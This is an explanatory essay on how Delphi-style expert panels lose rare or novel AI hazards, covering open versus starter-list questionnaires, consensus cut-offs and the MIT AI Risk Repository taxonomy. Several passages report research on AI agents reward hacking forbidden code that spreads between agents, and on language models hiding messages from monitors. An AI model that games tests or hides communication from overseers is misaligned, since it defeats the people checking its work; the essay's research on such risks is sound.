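# How expert panels lose new and minority-flagged AI hazards, and how to keep them

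## How expert panels list AI risks, and where a hazard can drop out

Governments, companies and researchers often ask a panel of experts what could go wrong with artificial intelligence (AI). The experts, or panelists, name possible harms and rate them, usually over several rounds of questionnaires, and the organizers publish the results as a list with the most serious harms at the top. A common format is the Delphi study, in which panelists answer anonymously and see the group's earlier answers in each new round. A study team writes the questionnaires, sorts the answers and decides what goes into the next round.

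A hazard is a possible source of harm, and a risk is a hazard together with the likelihood and severity of that harm. For example, a model that can write working computer viruses is a hazard, and the size of the risk depends on who can use the model and how much damage the viruses would do. Panels can lose hazards between the first questionnaire and the published list, especially those that only one or two experts noticed.

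### Why RAND built the method

The Delphi method came from the RAND Corporation, a California research organization that worked for the US Air Force. RAND researchers developed it in the late 1940s and early 1950s to improve social and technological forecasts, according to *RAND Methodological Guidance for Conducting and Critically Appraising Delphi Panels* (Khodyakov, Grant and colleagues, 2023). The first journal article on the method, *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963), already gave its purpose as obtaining the "most reliable opinion consensus" of a group of experts.

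*The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969) lists three problems with the obvious alternative, having the experts meet face to face. Whoever talks most sways the group, even though how much people talk has little to do with how much they know. Much of the conversation serves the members' own interests instead of the problem. And people go along with the majority. In experiments at RAND and elsewhere, a group's answer after face-to-face discussion was, more often than not, less accurate than the median (the middle value) of estimates people made without discussion.

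Delphi has four features meant to avoid this. Panelists answer anonymously, so nobody defers to a famous name or loses face by changing their mind. They answer the same questions at least twice. Between rounds, the study team gives them feedback summarizing the group's ratings and reasons, which replaces open discussion. The group's answer is a statistic, such as the median of the final round, rather than a text negotiated by a committee.

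Helmer (1967), in *Analysis of the Future*, illustrated the steps with the question of when a machine would understand standard IQ tests and score above 150. First-round estimates ran as late as 2100. In the second round, panelists saw the median and the range that held the middle half of the answers, and anyone whose new estimate lay outside that range had to give a reason. In the third round, everyone read those reasons, and anyone still outside the range had to explain why the opposing argument had failed to persuade them. In the fourth round, the panelists read these criticisms and gave their final estimates. The answers had converged on a median of 1990, with the middle half between 1985 and 2000, but no machine came close by 2000.

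People who study AI risk use Delphi because they have little else to go on. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points to limited historical experience and to AI incident databases that rely on voluntary reports, and so may favor incidents that drew public attention. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) gave thin data and rapid change as their reasons for running a Delphi study of 272 experts. Dalkey intended Delphi for this kind of material, which he called opinion. He placed it between knowledge, which has strong evidence behind it, and speculation, which has little or none. He had hardly any advice for decision-makers on speculation except to avoid it where possible, and a hazard that one panelist has only just thought of is often closer to speculation than to opinion.

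### Finding hazards and ranking them are different jobs

Risk managers distinguish risk identification, which means finding, recognizing and describing risks, from the later step of risk analysis, which estimates how likely and how severe they are. NSW Government's *Chapter 5*, a guide for public agencies in the Australian state of New South Wales, expresses identification as the question "What can happen and why?" The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says identification should account for future risks that remain uncertain or poorly characterized as well as familiar ones.

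Delphi's statistics suit ranking. When every panelist estimates the same quantity, Dalkey pointed out, the median is at least as close to the truth as half of the panel's answers, whatever their spread. If the truth lies above the median, every answer below the median is further off, and the reverse holds if the truth lies below it. A user who cannot tell good experts from bad ones therefore does at least as well with the median as with an expert picked at random.

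The argument fails when the task is to produce a list. If one panelist out of 20 names a hazard, some of the other 19 may consider it trivial and others may never have thought of it, but a blank looks the same in both cases. Scoring a mention as one and a blank as zero treats every blank as an estimate of zero, so the median for that hazard is zero however good the lone panelist's reasons are. At this stage, the group should gather everything that any member knows. Dalkey started from the same idea, that a group has at least as much relevant information as any one member. He added that it also has at least as much misinformation, so a panel can't simply publish everything its members suggest.

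Nasa, Schultz and Battaglini (2026), in *The Same Instrument, Differently Tuned*, stress that people design a Delphi questionnaire to generate agreement, not merely to measure the opinions panelists already hold. But however carefully a panel rates the hazards on its list, and however closely its members agree, the ratings don't cover a hazard that was left off. Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia (2026), in *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks*, note that all later analysis depends on the initial pool.

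For *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (1964), Gordon and Helmer surveyed 82 respondents in six panels, on subjects from automation to war prevention, and gave each panel four questionnaires. They listed as a shortcoming that such a study "cannot hope to uncover the unexpected."

### An invented panel

The following example, including its numbers, is invented to show how a hazard moves through the process. Twenty panelists each write down the AI hazards that worry them. A mention is one panelist naming one hazard. The panel produces 150 mentions, which the study team sorts into 60 distinct hazards.

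| Who named the hazard | Hazards | Mentions |
|---|---|---|
| One panelist | 30 | 30 |
| Two panelists | 12 | 24 |
| Three or more panelists | 18 | 96 |
| Total | 60 | 150 |

Half of the hazards are single-mention hazards, meaning that exactly one panelist raised them, yet they make up only a fifth of the mentions. One of them reads: AI agents learn to cheat by watching other agents. (An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks with little human direction.)

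The hazard in this fictional example is real. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test, which they could pass only by writing code that their instructions forbade. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated, compared with 94% of those in teams who saw a teammate's cheat labeled "accepted". In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others. However, one model, Claude Opus 5.5, followed the rule in every case, and all the tasks were programming problems. A panelist who wrote that line on a questionnaire would still have been right, but the other 19 would have had no way of knowing.

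A minority-flagged hazard is one that only a small share of the panel raised or rated as serious, while a novel hazard is one that the published classifications of AI risks in use, called taxonomies, do not name. Environmental harm is one of the 24 risks that Saeri and colleagues asked about, so it is not novel, but on a panel of security specialists perhaps one person would bring it up. Conversely, after a new product reaches the market, a dozen panelists may all name a danger that no taxonomy includes yet. The cheating agents are a minority concern on the invented panel. Whether they are also novel depends on the taxonomy, because one may have an entry for cheating on tests but none for cheating that spreads. A study team needs to count panelists to find minority-flagged hazards and check the taxonomies to find novel ones.

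### Five places to lose a hazard

A hazard can drop out because nobody raises it, because the study team merges it into something broader, because its author abandons it after feedback, because a cut-off removes it, or because the published report leaves it out.

Panelists begin with what comes to mind. Zhou and colleagues note that participants in AI risk assessments anchor on familiar risks such as privacy and security and overlook indirect ones. The wording of the question can also narrow what panelists list. Gordon and Helmer gave their science panel an open first round, in which panelists answer in their own words without a list in front of them. But they asked for breakthroughs that the panelists regarded as "urgently needed" as well as feasible, so someone who feared an unwelcome breakthrough had no obvious place to write it. Many later studies have no open round. Khodyakov and colleagues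 explain that in the version of Delphi common in medicine, a review of existing evidence essentially replaced it. A hazard without published evidence is then added only if the study team invites additions. Hazards that nobody writes down are also the hardest losses to detect afterwards, because the study's files have no record of them.

The team then has to decide which of the 150 mentions describe the same hazard. Suppose it files the cheating agents under "AI systems exploit flaws in how people score them". That wording is accurate, but it leaves out the word "watching", which was the panelist's whole point. A company that reads the entry could reasonably test its agents one at a time, find that few of them cheat, and stop there. Vaid's results suggest that such tests miss the problem.

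The next step is feedback, when panelists with extreme answers must justify them. Helmer observed that this duty caused panelists without strong convictions to move toward the median, while those who felt they had a good argument tended to hold out. This is how the method should work if a lone panelist is guessing, but it works less well if the panelist is right and unsure. Although panelists are anonymous, they can still see which way the group leans, and Nasa and colleagues warn that this can suppress legitimate dissent. Some panelists quit between rounds instead of changing their minds. This attrition may be higher among dissenters, and if the only panelist who named a hazard quits, nobody is left to argue for it. Adding rounds does not solve the problem, because according to Khodyakov and colleagues it increases attrition, and some panelists may give in just to finish.

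A hazard that survives this far then faces a cut-off, usually a consensus threshold, which is the level of agreement at which an item counts as agreed. Khodyakov and colleagues give the example of 75% of ratings above 7 on a scale from 1 to 9. On the invented panel, that means 15 people must give an 8 or a 9, so the panelist who raised the cheating agents has to persuade 14 colleagues. Study teams also cut items at their own discretion. Gordon and Helmer collated and pared the science panel's first answers into 49 items. They judged that ten of these had reached reasonable consensus, picked 17 of the remaining 39 for further questions, and dropped the other 22.

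The last point at which a hazard can drop out is the published report. One of those 49 items was the idea that machines would become the most significant source of intelligence on earth, but the published chart of the science panel's 31 breakthroughs omits it. The automation panel in the same study took up the related question about IQ tests, but a reader looking for the broader idea has to search the questionnaires that Gordon and Helmer reprinted in the appendix. Nasa and colleagues want study teams to go further and report persistent disagreement as rigorously as agreement, since such disagreement often shows where more research is needed.

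### The case for consensus

A panel that kept every hazard would also be of little use. A lone warning may be an error, or it may come from misreading the question. The middle half of answers to the first version of the IQ question extended to "never", but the upper end of that range fell to 2025 after the team made the wording more precise. A warning may also be about a danger the expert brings up whatever the question. Someone put telepathy on the science panel's list, and the panel as a whole dated it later than anything else on the chart, which was useful to readers. Readers also need a short list, because a regulator with the staff to investigate ten hazards cannot do much with a list of 60.

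There is evidence that pooling helps, at least with numerical estimates. In Dalkey's data, the average error fell as groups grew to 29 members, the largest size he tried, and pairs of larger groups gave more similar answers than pairs of smaller ones. But his subjects were university students answering almanac questions with known answers, and no answer key exists for AI hazards. Sackman (1974) called conventional Delphi unreliable and scientifically unvalidated in *Delphi Assessment*, a critique that RAND itself published.

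Gordon and Helmer faced the objection that their emphasis on the median worked against the "far-out predictor", who may turn out to be right. They replied that, in principle, a panel using their method rejects a far-out opinion only if its proponent fails to justify it to the other members. They conceded that they had not followed this principle closely enough, and that they should have pressed harder for the reasons behind minority opinions and let the panel criticize those reasons, even if that took an extra round. Under that rule, a panel may reject the argument about cheating agents after hearing it, but may not drop the hazard just because only one person thought of it.

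## Choosing an open first round or a starter list

A panel can weigh the argument for a hazard only if somebody writes the hazard down, and that depends partly on the first questionnaire. The study team can ask an open question or give panelists a starter list of hazards to react to. A list saves everyone work and reminds experts of hazards they had forgotten, but it can also make them less likely to think of any that aren't on it.

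### Four ways to begin

After an open first round, like the one Gordon and Helmer gave their science panel, the team merges the answers and the panel rates the merged list in the second round. Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) used this design in *Forecasting AI Progress* to set priorities for research on AI forecasting, so their panel listed research questions and methods where a risk panel would list hazards. They invited 32 experts, and 15 answered four questions with no limit on length. One question asked for topics they considered important but neglected, which is close to asking directly for minority views. Four facilitators removed duplicates, linked common themes and sent the summary back to the 15 for comments. Twelve of the 15 then scored the items for importance and feasibility. The facilitators had listed first the topics they thought interested the panel most, so a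 topic that only one expert cared about probably appeared near the end.

The other designs use a list. In the simplest, which resembles the medical version of Delphi, the team compiles hazards from published work and panelists rate them from the first round on. Many teams add a box where panelists can write in missing hazards. A team can also ask the open question first and show the list only after panelists have answered.

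An open question requires a lot of coding, which here means deciding which answers describe the same thing. The invented panel of 20 produced 150 mentions. If two people each spend two minutes on every mention, coding takes ten hours of work in total, plus time to discuss disagreements. Panelists wait in the meantime. The open question also uses up a round, so a three-round study has only two left for ratings. With a starter list, the team does its work beforehand, and a panelist who spends 15 seconds on each of 60 hazards finishes in 15 minutes. Asking the open question and then showing a list takes the team nearly as much work as both designs together, because it has to prepare the list and code the answers.

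### The car that would not start

The best-known evidence that a list narrows people's thinking is an experiment about cars that Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein published in 1978. They described its design and results again in *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980). The experiment used a fault tree, a diagram that breaks a failure down into its possible causes. The tree had six main branches for why a car might not start (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems".

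A group of 93 students saw the whole tree and estimated how many of every 100 starting failures each branch caused. Two smaller groups saw trees with three of the six branches removed. Everyone read that the branches probably did not cover all possibilities, which was why the tree had an "other" branch.

Someone who noticed the gaps would have moved the missing branches' share into "other". The students with the full tree gave 19.5% to the starting system, 14.4% to ignition, 5.1% to mischief and 7.8% to other problems. Without the first three branches, "other" should have risen to 46.8%, but it rose only to 14%. Professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience, did the same task with the same branches missing.

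| Who | Missing branches | "Other" with full tree | "Other" with branches missing | What "other" should have been |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students | Battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

Slovic and colleagues concluded that the mechanics were almost as insensitive to the gaps as the students. That seems a little harsh, since with the same branches missing, the mechanics moved 41% of the missing share into "other", while the students moved 16%. But only 13 mechanics saw the full tree and 16 the shorter one, so the difference may not mean much. In *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (2000), people who knew more about the subject were also less biased, though even they did not fully adjust.

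In a second study, Slovic and colleagues got the same result and also found that people who saw a tree with missing branches thought a car was less likely to fail to start, whatever the cause. A short list of AI hazards might likewise make AI as a whole look safer.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations. The causes on a missing branch may not come to mind (availability). People may think of a cause but count it under a remaining branch because the labels are vague (ambiguity). Or they may trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important (credibility). The researchers varied the credibility of the story behind the tree, and separately examined which causes people came up with and how they sorted causes into branches. Availability was a broad problem, and ambiguity made it worse where a tree's designers could not remove that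 ambiguity. Credibility explained none of the effect, even though people had clear ideas about what a credible tree looks like.

The right remedy depends on why panelists miss hazards that are not on the list. If they trust the list too much, a note saying that it is incomplete might be enough, though such a note did not help the students much. If the missing hazards do not come to mind, the team has to help panelists find them, or ask panelists for hazards before showing the list.

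According to *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* (2005), people may also start by giving every category an equal share and then adjust too little. With seven branches, an equal share is about 14%. With four, it is 25%, well below the 47% or 61% that "other" should have received. The bias was weaker in people who knew the subject better, but even top experts in decision analysis showed it. The way a team divides its list can therefore affect the results. If the panel has to divide probability among the entries, splitting cyberattacks into four entries while leaving loss of control as one would raise the total for cyberattacks.

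None of these experiments had AI experts list hazards. The direction of the effects probably carries over to them, but the numbers do not. Shares of car failures have to add up to 100, so the visible branches gain whatever "other" loses. Risk panels often rate each hazard separately, and then the main loss is that nobody adds the missing hazards. Most people also know about flat batteries and only need reminding, whereas panelists may have to work out a new AI hazard for themselves. Expertise may help less too, since few people have 15 years of experience with the AI systems they are assessing.

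### What hints and examples do

Memory researchers have studied a simpler version of the problem since 1968. People study a list of words and later try to recall it, some with part of the list as a hint. The researchers count only the words that were not given as hints. People who got hints usually recall fewer of these words than people who did not, an effect known as part-list cueing. Pepe, Moyer and colleagues (2023), in *Deceitful Hints*, collected 109 samples with 5,605 participants and found a robust, medium-sized impairment. The impairment did not depend significantly on the number of hints, and some experiments have produced it with as few as four.

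Panelists, however, draw on general knowledge rather than a list of AI hazards they have just studied, and the results for general knowledge are mixed. Pepe and colleagues left such studies out of their calculation and described them separately. In one, hints made people worse at naming celebrities but not at naming US states. In another, people got worse at naming the states too. A study with eight topics, among them planets, Pixar films and recent presidents, found that hints hurt recall on some topics and helped on others. The effect also weakens as more time passes between learning and recall, and after half an hour or more the hints can start to help. An expert may be trying to remember a paper from last year, a much longer delay than the five minutes a student might face when recalling a word.

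The review *The Many Faces of Part-List Cuing* cites an experiment in which people recalled more of a categorized list when they saw the category names. A heading such as "harms to children" might therefore help panelists remember hazards, whereas listing five examples under it could make others harder to remember.

Listing hazards takes imagination as well as memory. The closest evidence on how examples affect imagination comes from design research, where people see examples and then produce their own ideas. *Fixation or inspiration* (Sio, Kotovsky and Cagan, 2015) combined 43 such studies. People who saw examples had ideas in fewer categories, and more of their ideas resembled the examples. Their ideas were also more novel, especially when the examples were few and uncommon. The smaller number of categories matters most for a risk panel, which wants to cover as many kinds of harm as possible.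 If a team has to illustrate what it means by a hazard, one or two unusual examples would work better than the ten best known.

A short list of additions doesn't prove that the examples made panelists miss hazards. *Exposure effects in design idea generation* gives two competing explanations for the lack of variety in designers' ideas. Designers may conform to the examples without noticing, or the examples may already include solutions they would have thought of anyway. Similarly, if a starter list only covers obvious hazards that panelists would have named themselves, they add little but no hazards are lost, whereas panelists who conform to the list miss hazards. To tell which happened, a team would have to give similar panels different questionnaires and compare the complete lists, including the items the team supplied.

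### What people forget without a list

An open question can also miss important items. In three studies in *Generating Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2008), people facing important decisions listed the objectives that mattered to them but left out nearly half of those they later identified as relevant. They considered the missing objectives almost as important as the ones they had listed. The researchers found the same pattern in a strategic decision at a high-tech company.

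That missing half may be an overestimate, because objectives tend to look sensible once somebody else has written them down, and so do hazards. Still, if people can't list all their own goals, it would be odd to expect 20 experts to list all the dangers of AI.

What comes to mind also depends on what people have heard lately. In research that Slovic and colleagues describe, students and members of the League of Women Voters, a US civic group, estimated how common 41 causes of death were. They thought accidents killed as many people as diseases, when diseases killed about 15 times as many. Two newspapers had run more than three times as many articles about accidents as about diseases. The correlation between people's estimates and the number of deaths reported in the papers was about 0.70, although public concern may also influence what newspapers cover. An open round held a week after a famous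 deepfake would probably draw many suggestions about deepfakes.

Starter lists have a related problem, because talking about an unlikely danger makes it easier to imagine and can make it seem more likely. Slovic and colleagues give the example of scientists who publicly raised remote risks of recombinant DNA research, which combines genes from different organisms. In much of the debate that followed, people forgot that the dangers were hypothetical. Putting a hazard on a starter list may likewise raise its rating a little.

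A list does give everyone the same wording. Medical researchers especially need this because they can't compare trials that measure different things. *The COMET Handbook* (Williamson, Altman and colleagues, 2017) cites a review of cancer trials in which more than 25,000 outcomes appeared only once or twice. An AI panel with an open first round faces the same difficulty on a smaller scale. "Agents copy each other's cheating" and "bad habits spread between models" could describe one hazard or two, and the team may have to guess.

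Neither format makes up for having the wrong people on the panel. Williamson and colleagues describe OMERACT, an international group that works on what rheumatology trials should measure. It held its first conference in 1992 and did not initially include patients. In 2002 it held a workshop on patients' perspectives, and fatigue emerged as a major outcome in rheumatoid arthritis. OMERACT then agreed to consider adding fatigue to the core set.

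Teams can also ask the open question better. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010), in *Improving the generation of decision objectives*, tried several ways of getting people to name more objectives. Giving people category names raised the number of objectives without lowering their quality, and so did warning them that important objectives were missing and challenging them to do better. The other methods, including showing people sample objectives, helped less.

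A risk panel's headings could describe ways things go wrong. Slovic and colleagues list several that experts tend to overlook, such as human error, slow cumulative effects, people's reactions to safety measures, and single events that disable several safeguards. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, one fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems because their electrical cables ran too close together. A heading like "one cause that defeats several safeguards" names no particular AI hazard, so it seems less likely to make a panelist forget one.

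Requiring a minimum number of hazards may be less wise. In *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who came up with more causes of failure gave a smaller share to "all other problems" than those who came up with fewer. They found the task harder and apparently took this as a sign that other problems were rare. People who knew the subject well relied more on the causes they had recalled. Asking panelists to name at least ten hazards could therefore lengthen the list but make newcomers to the subject underrate what is still missing.

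### What panelists add to a starter list

Medical studies give an idea of how much panelists contribute through a box for additions. Many use Delphi to agree on a core outcome set, the minimum that every trial for a given condition should measure. In four of them, panelists rated a starter list in the first round. *A core outcome set for cranioplasty following stroke or traumatic brain injury* covers an operation to repair the skull, and *Developing a core outcome set for interventions to improve discharge* covers patients leaving psychiatric wards. *Core outcome set for clinical studies of postoperative ileus after intestinal surgery* covers bowels that stop working after an operation, and *PAVFCOS* covers fistulas, which are abnormal passages between parts of the body.

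| Study | Items on the starter list | Suggestions from panelists | Additions in round two |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A core outcome set for cranioplasty following stroke or traumatic brain injury* | 56 | 45 | 4 |
| *Developing a core outcome set for interventions to improve discharge* | 82 | 7 | 2 |
| *Core outcome set for clinical studies of postoperative ileus after intestinal surgery* | 75 | 8 after merging | 8 |
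| *PAVFCOS* | 46 | No new outcomes | 0 |

The four teams supplied 259 items and their panels added 14, or about one for every 18 supplied. These are only four studies, and others may differ.

In the skull study, ten of the panel's 45 suggestions were not outcomes, and 22 repeated something already on the list, directly or indirectly. The steering committee voted on the remaining 13 and added four. The panel never rated the other nine, although they were also new outcomes. In the study of psychiatric wards, only one of the 50 outcomes in the second round reached consensus, so at least one of the panel's two additions did not.

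Panelists may have added so little because the lists were good. The bowel study drew on a systematic review, focus groups and its steering committee before its panel began. Medicine also has decades of trials to search, which AI lacks. But the lists may also have narrowed panelists' thinking, and responses from a panel that has seen a list can't show what it would have written without one. Panelists may also be too tired to add much if the box for new items comes after 50 or more ratings.

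Some teams limit suggested additions from the start. In *A core outcome set for adult cardiac surgery trials*, each participant could name up to two new outcomes. Participants could also suggest better wording and point out overlaps, and the team presented the outcomes in random order, which avoids favoring the ones at the top. Under the stricter plan in *Frequency of Prenatal Care Visits*, the steering group would review an addition only if two or more participants suggested it. That keeps the workload down, but on a risk panel it would exclude any hazard that is missing from the starter list and suggested by only one participant.

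### The chance that anyone names a hazard

An open round can easily miss a hazard. Suppose each of 20 panelists independently has the same chance p of naming a certain hazard. The probability that none of them names it is (1 − p)^20, so the probability that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^20.

| Chance that one panelist names it | Chance that at least one of 20 does | Chance that at least two do |
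|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88% | 61% |
| 5% | 64% | 26% |
| 2% | 33% | 6% |
| 1% | 18% | 2% |

If p is 2%, the panel has only a 33% chance of catching the hazard, even with an open question. If seeing a list first cut p to 1%, that chance would fall to 18%. Requiring two people to suggest an addition lowers it further, to 6% even when p stays at 2%.

Adding panelists raises the chance of catching a hazard, but a team needs 114 of them for a 90% chance when p = 2%, and 230 when p = 1%. Declined invitations lower the chance. At p = 2%, the 32 experts whom Gruetzemacher and colleagues invited would have had a 48% chance of naming a given item, while the 15 who answered had a 26% chance.

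Real panelists differ from one another, which usually makes the panel more likely to name a hazard. Suppose one of the 20 studies groups of AI agents and has a 40% chance of naming the hazard of cheating that spreads, while the other 19 have no chance. The average is still 2%, but the panel's chance of naming the hazard is now 40%, up from 33% when each panelist had a 2% chance. If all 20 read the same papers and would either all name the hazard or all miss it, the panel's chance falls to 2%. Twenty people from one laboratory may therefore name fewer hazards than ten people from ten different fields.

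The formula also applies to the box on a starter list, using whatever p remains once panelists have seen the list. It does not apply to hazards the team has listed itself, since every panelist sees those. If a team already knows about a rare hazard, listing it is much safer than hoping somebody brings it up.

### Which design to use

A starter list that panelists rate from the first round makes sense when the goal is to rank known hazards. It suits a team that wants to compare its results with an earlier study, or whose panelists have only 20 minutes to spare. The team can report which of the listed hazards worry experts most, but it should not claim to have looked for new ones.

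Adding a box for suggestions takes little effort, and there is rarely a good reason to leave it out. The team should let the panel rate every addition that describes a distinct hazard, including those that only one person suggested. It should expect to discard duplicates, and it should not treat an empty box as proof that the list is complete.

An open first round is worth the effort when the technology is new or the existing lists come from a different field, provided the team has people to code the answers. It works best with a large and varied panel. A small panel that relies on the open question alone will miss many hazards, including familiar ones that nobody happened to think of.

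An open question followed by a list looks like the best choice for most AI risk panels, because they have to find hazards as well as rank them. The evidence is indirect, since it comes from experiments about cars, memory and personal goals. Panelists would first answer the open question under a few broad headings. The team would then tell them that important hazards are probably missing and ask them to try once more. Only after submitting those answers would they see the list, with a box for anything it brings to mind. Panelists should not be able to edit their first answers after seeing the list, and the team should record the stage at which each hazard came up.

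A team with a large panel can reduce coding by asking only a random part of it the open question. If 90 people from a panel of 272, the size of Saeri and colleagues' panel, answered the open question, there would be an 84% chance that at least one of them named a hazard with p = 2%. The rest could start with the list and the box, and the team could then check whether they came up with fewer hazards of their own.

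## Starting from an existing AI risk taxonomy

A study team that wants a starter list can usually borrow one. Saeri and colleagues, for example, used the categories of the MIT AI Risk Repository, a public database of AI risks, for their panel of 272 experts. In an article by MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, project lead Peter Slattery worried that decision-makers would consult incomplete overviews and develop "collective blind spots". The repository makes this less likely because it combines dozens of lists. But if none of those lists includes a hazard, the repository's taxonomy won't either, and a panel that starts from it may never discuss that hazard.

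### From 17,288 records to 24 categories

For *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) looked for documents that propose a structured classification of AI risks. Their searches and experts' suggestions produced 17,288 records. Software that learned from the reviewers' choices put promising records first, and the reviewers stopped after screening 7,945. They read 91 documents in full and kept 43. By March 2025 they had added 22 more that experts and users of the website recommended, for a total of 65. They extracted 1,612 risks from these documents, staying close to the original wording.

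The team sorted the risks using best-fit framework synthesis, which starts from an existing taxonomy and changes it wherever the material does not fit. They chose a 2022 taxonomy of risks from language models by Laura Weidinger and colleagues, which was among the most cited and most comprehensive. It had six broad areas and 20 narrower categories. One researcher tried to sort 100 risks into it and looked for themes among those that did not fit. Many were about technical failures, security weaknesses or competition between developers, so the team added categories for these. The researcher then sorted another 100 risks and, after more changes, the remaining 577. During this process, the number of narrower categories rose to 24, fell to 22 and rose to 23. The current version has a 24th, multi-agent risks, which was added later.

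The team put each risk in at most one category, even if it fitted several. It placed 1,409 of the 1,612 risks and left 203 without a category. Many of the 203 are probably too vague to place. When the team classified the same risks by cause, 135 were described in too little detail and 87 did not meet its definition of a risk. The 203 are still worth reading for anyone looking for novel hazards, since a hazard that fits no category could be among them.

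The table shows how often each category appears. The labels are shortened.

| Category | Share of frameworks | Share of risks |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | 63% | 6% |
| Compromise of privacy | 59% | 5% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 57% | 5% |
| Lack of capability or robustness | 56% | 9% |
| Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale | 51% | 6% |
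| AI pursuing its own goals | 48% | 7% |
| Power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits | 41% | 4% |
| Inequality and declining job quality | 41% | 3% |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 40% | 5% |
| Environmental harm | 38% | 4% |
| Security vulnerabilities and attacks | 37% | 7% |
| False or misleading information | 37% | 3% |
| Devaluation of human effort | 35% | 2% |
| Exposure to toxic content | 33% | 8% |
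| Loss of human agency and autonomy | 33% | 3% |
| Lack of transparency or interpretability | 33% | 3% |
| Overreliance and unsafe use | 32% | 4% |
| Governance failure | 30% | 4% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 25% | 4% |
| Competitive dynamics | 21% | 1% |
| Unequal performance across groups | 17% | 1% |
| Pollution of the information ecosystem | 16% | 1% |
| Multi-agent risks | 5% | 3% |
| AI welfare and rights | 3% | under 1% |

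No framework covers all 24 categories. The broadest covers 19 and the average is eight, so a team that started from one typical framework would miss two-thirds of the categories.

These percentages measure how many authors wrote about a subject, and the database has no information on how likely or severe each risk is. The two columns can also rank subjects differently. Multi-agent risks appear in far fewer frameworks than competitive dynamics but make up three times as large a share of the risks, probably because one long report split the subject into many entries.

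### Why published lists favor familiar hazards

The repository's selection rules make it hard for a new hazard to get in. The team excluded commentaries, non-English documents, and work on a single sector or risk category. These rules make sense for a team that wanted broad classifications, but the first paper on a new hazard often covers only that hazard. The hazard is then left out until somebody includes it in a broader list.

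The frameworks also borrow from one another. Twenty of the 65 are narrative reviews of earlier literature. Three are by Weidinger and various coauthors, and the two earlier ones cover the same 13 categories. Each of those categories therefore counts twice, although much the same people wrote both frameworks. This double counting matters little for discrimination, which appears in dozens of frameworks, but two extra frameworks would nearly double the share of a category near the bottom of the table.

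Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that they have probably missed some risks that their sources missed. Their synthesis can still include a rare hazard if at least one author has put it in a framework the team finds. For example, they gave AI welfare, meaning the interests that AI systems might have if they became sentient, its own category, although it was a minor theme that only two of the frameworks discuss.

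### The late arrival of multi-agent risks

The Paris Peace Forum's *MIT AI Risk Repository* (2025), a project summary for that year's AI Action Summit, describes a version of the repository with 43 frameworks and 23 categories. None of the categories was for harm that arises when AI systems interact with each other.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, February 19, 2025) sets out a taxonomy of multi-agent risks. It distinguishes miscoordination, in which agents with the same goal get in each other's way; conflict, which occurs between agents with different goals; and collusion, in which agents cooperate when they should not. Slattery's team learned of the report by consulting experts, and the next version of the team's own taxonomy, which covers documents added up to March 2025, has a category for multi-agent risks.

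One reason for the delay may be that few people had been looking for multi-agent risks. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report*, which announced the taxonomy, says that most research and policy discussion had focused on single agents or on less advanced AI. Even after the update, only about three of the 65 frameworks included multi-agent risks. If the team had required ten frameworks to agree before it created a category, the taxonomy would still have none for multi-agent risks. The team included the report, although a strict reading of its rule against documents on a single category of risk might have excluded it.

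A panel that used the 23 categories could not have rated these hazards separately. Hammond and colleagues give the example of driving models, some trained on US customs for yielding to emergency vehicles and others on Indian ones. Both customs are meant to clear the road, but together the models blocked it in 77.5% of the scenarios tested. A panelist could have filed this under "lack of capability or robustness", but as with the cheating agents, tests of one model at a time would miss the problem. Collusion is just as hard to place in the categories. Other researchers cited in the repository found that language models could hide messages to each other in ordinary text, and that equally capable models monitoring them did not detect the messages.

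The cheating agents themselves would probably have fallen under "AI pursuing its own goals", whose description includes reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task as intended). In the newer taxonomy, they could also fall under multi-agent risks, which better fits how the cheating spreads.

Updates do not necessarily bring new categories. In *Repository Updates* (2024), the MIT AI Risk Repository team committed to adding frameworks regularly. Its *Repository Update* (2025) reported nine more frameworks and about 200 more entries, for a total of over 1,700 coded risks. But a study published in September 2026 still used 24 categories. The new entries may fit the existing categories, or researchers may prefer to keep the categories stable so that they can compare results.

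### Are deskilling and addiction missing?

In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) argue that AI developers and technical researchers overlook two hazards. One is deskilling, in which people gradually lose a skill because they leave a task to AI. The other is addiction to AI systems such as companion chatbots.

They first did a keyword search of the documentation for 2022–2025 models from seven families, including GPT, Gemini and Claude, and checked by hand whether each match had the relevant meaning. Discrimination was a standard concern from the start, and attention to cyberattacks and weapons grew over time, but deskilling and addiction received little attention. They then searched the titles and abstracts of papers at leading AI conferences. Of about 18,000 papers from 2025, more than 2,000 were about AI safety, but only ten were about threats to cognition or mental health. They found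 none on deskilling and just two on addiction.

These numbers are rough because there were too many conference papers to check by hand. Chalkidis and Søgaard list "offload", "deskill" and "skill degradation" as the keywords for deskilling. None of these appears in the title of *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a study they cite, so a keyword search would find it only if its abstract contained one. They treat the counts as evidence of a trend.

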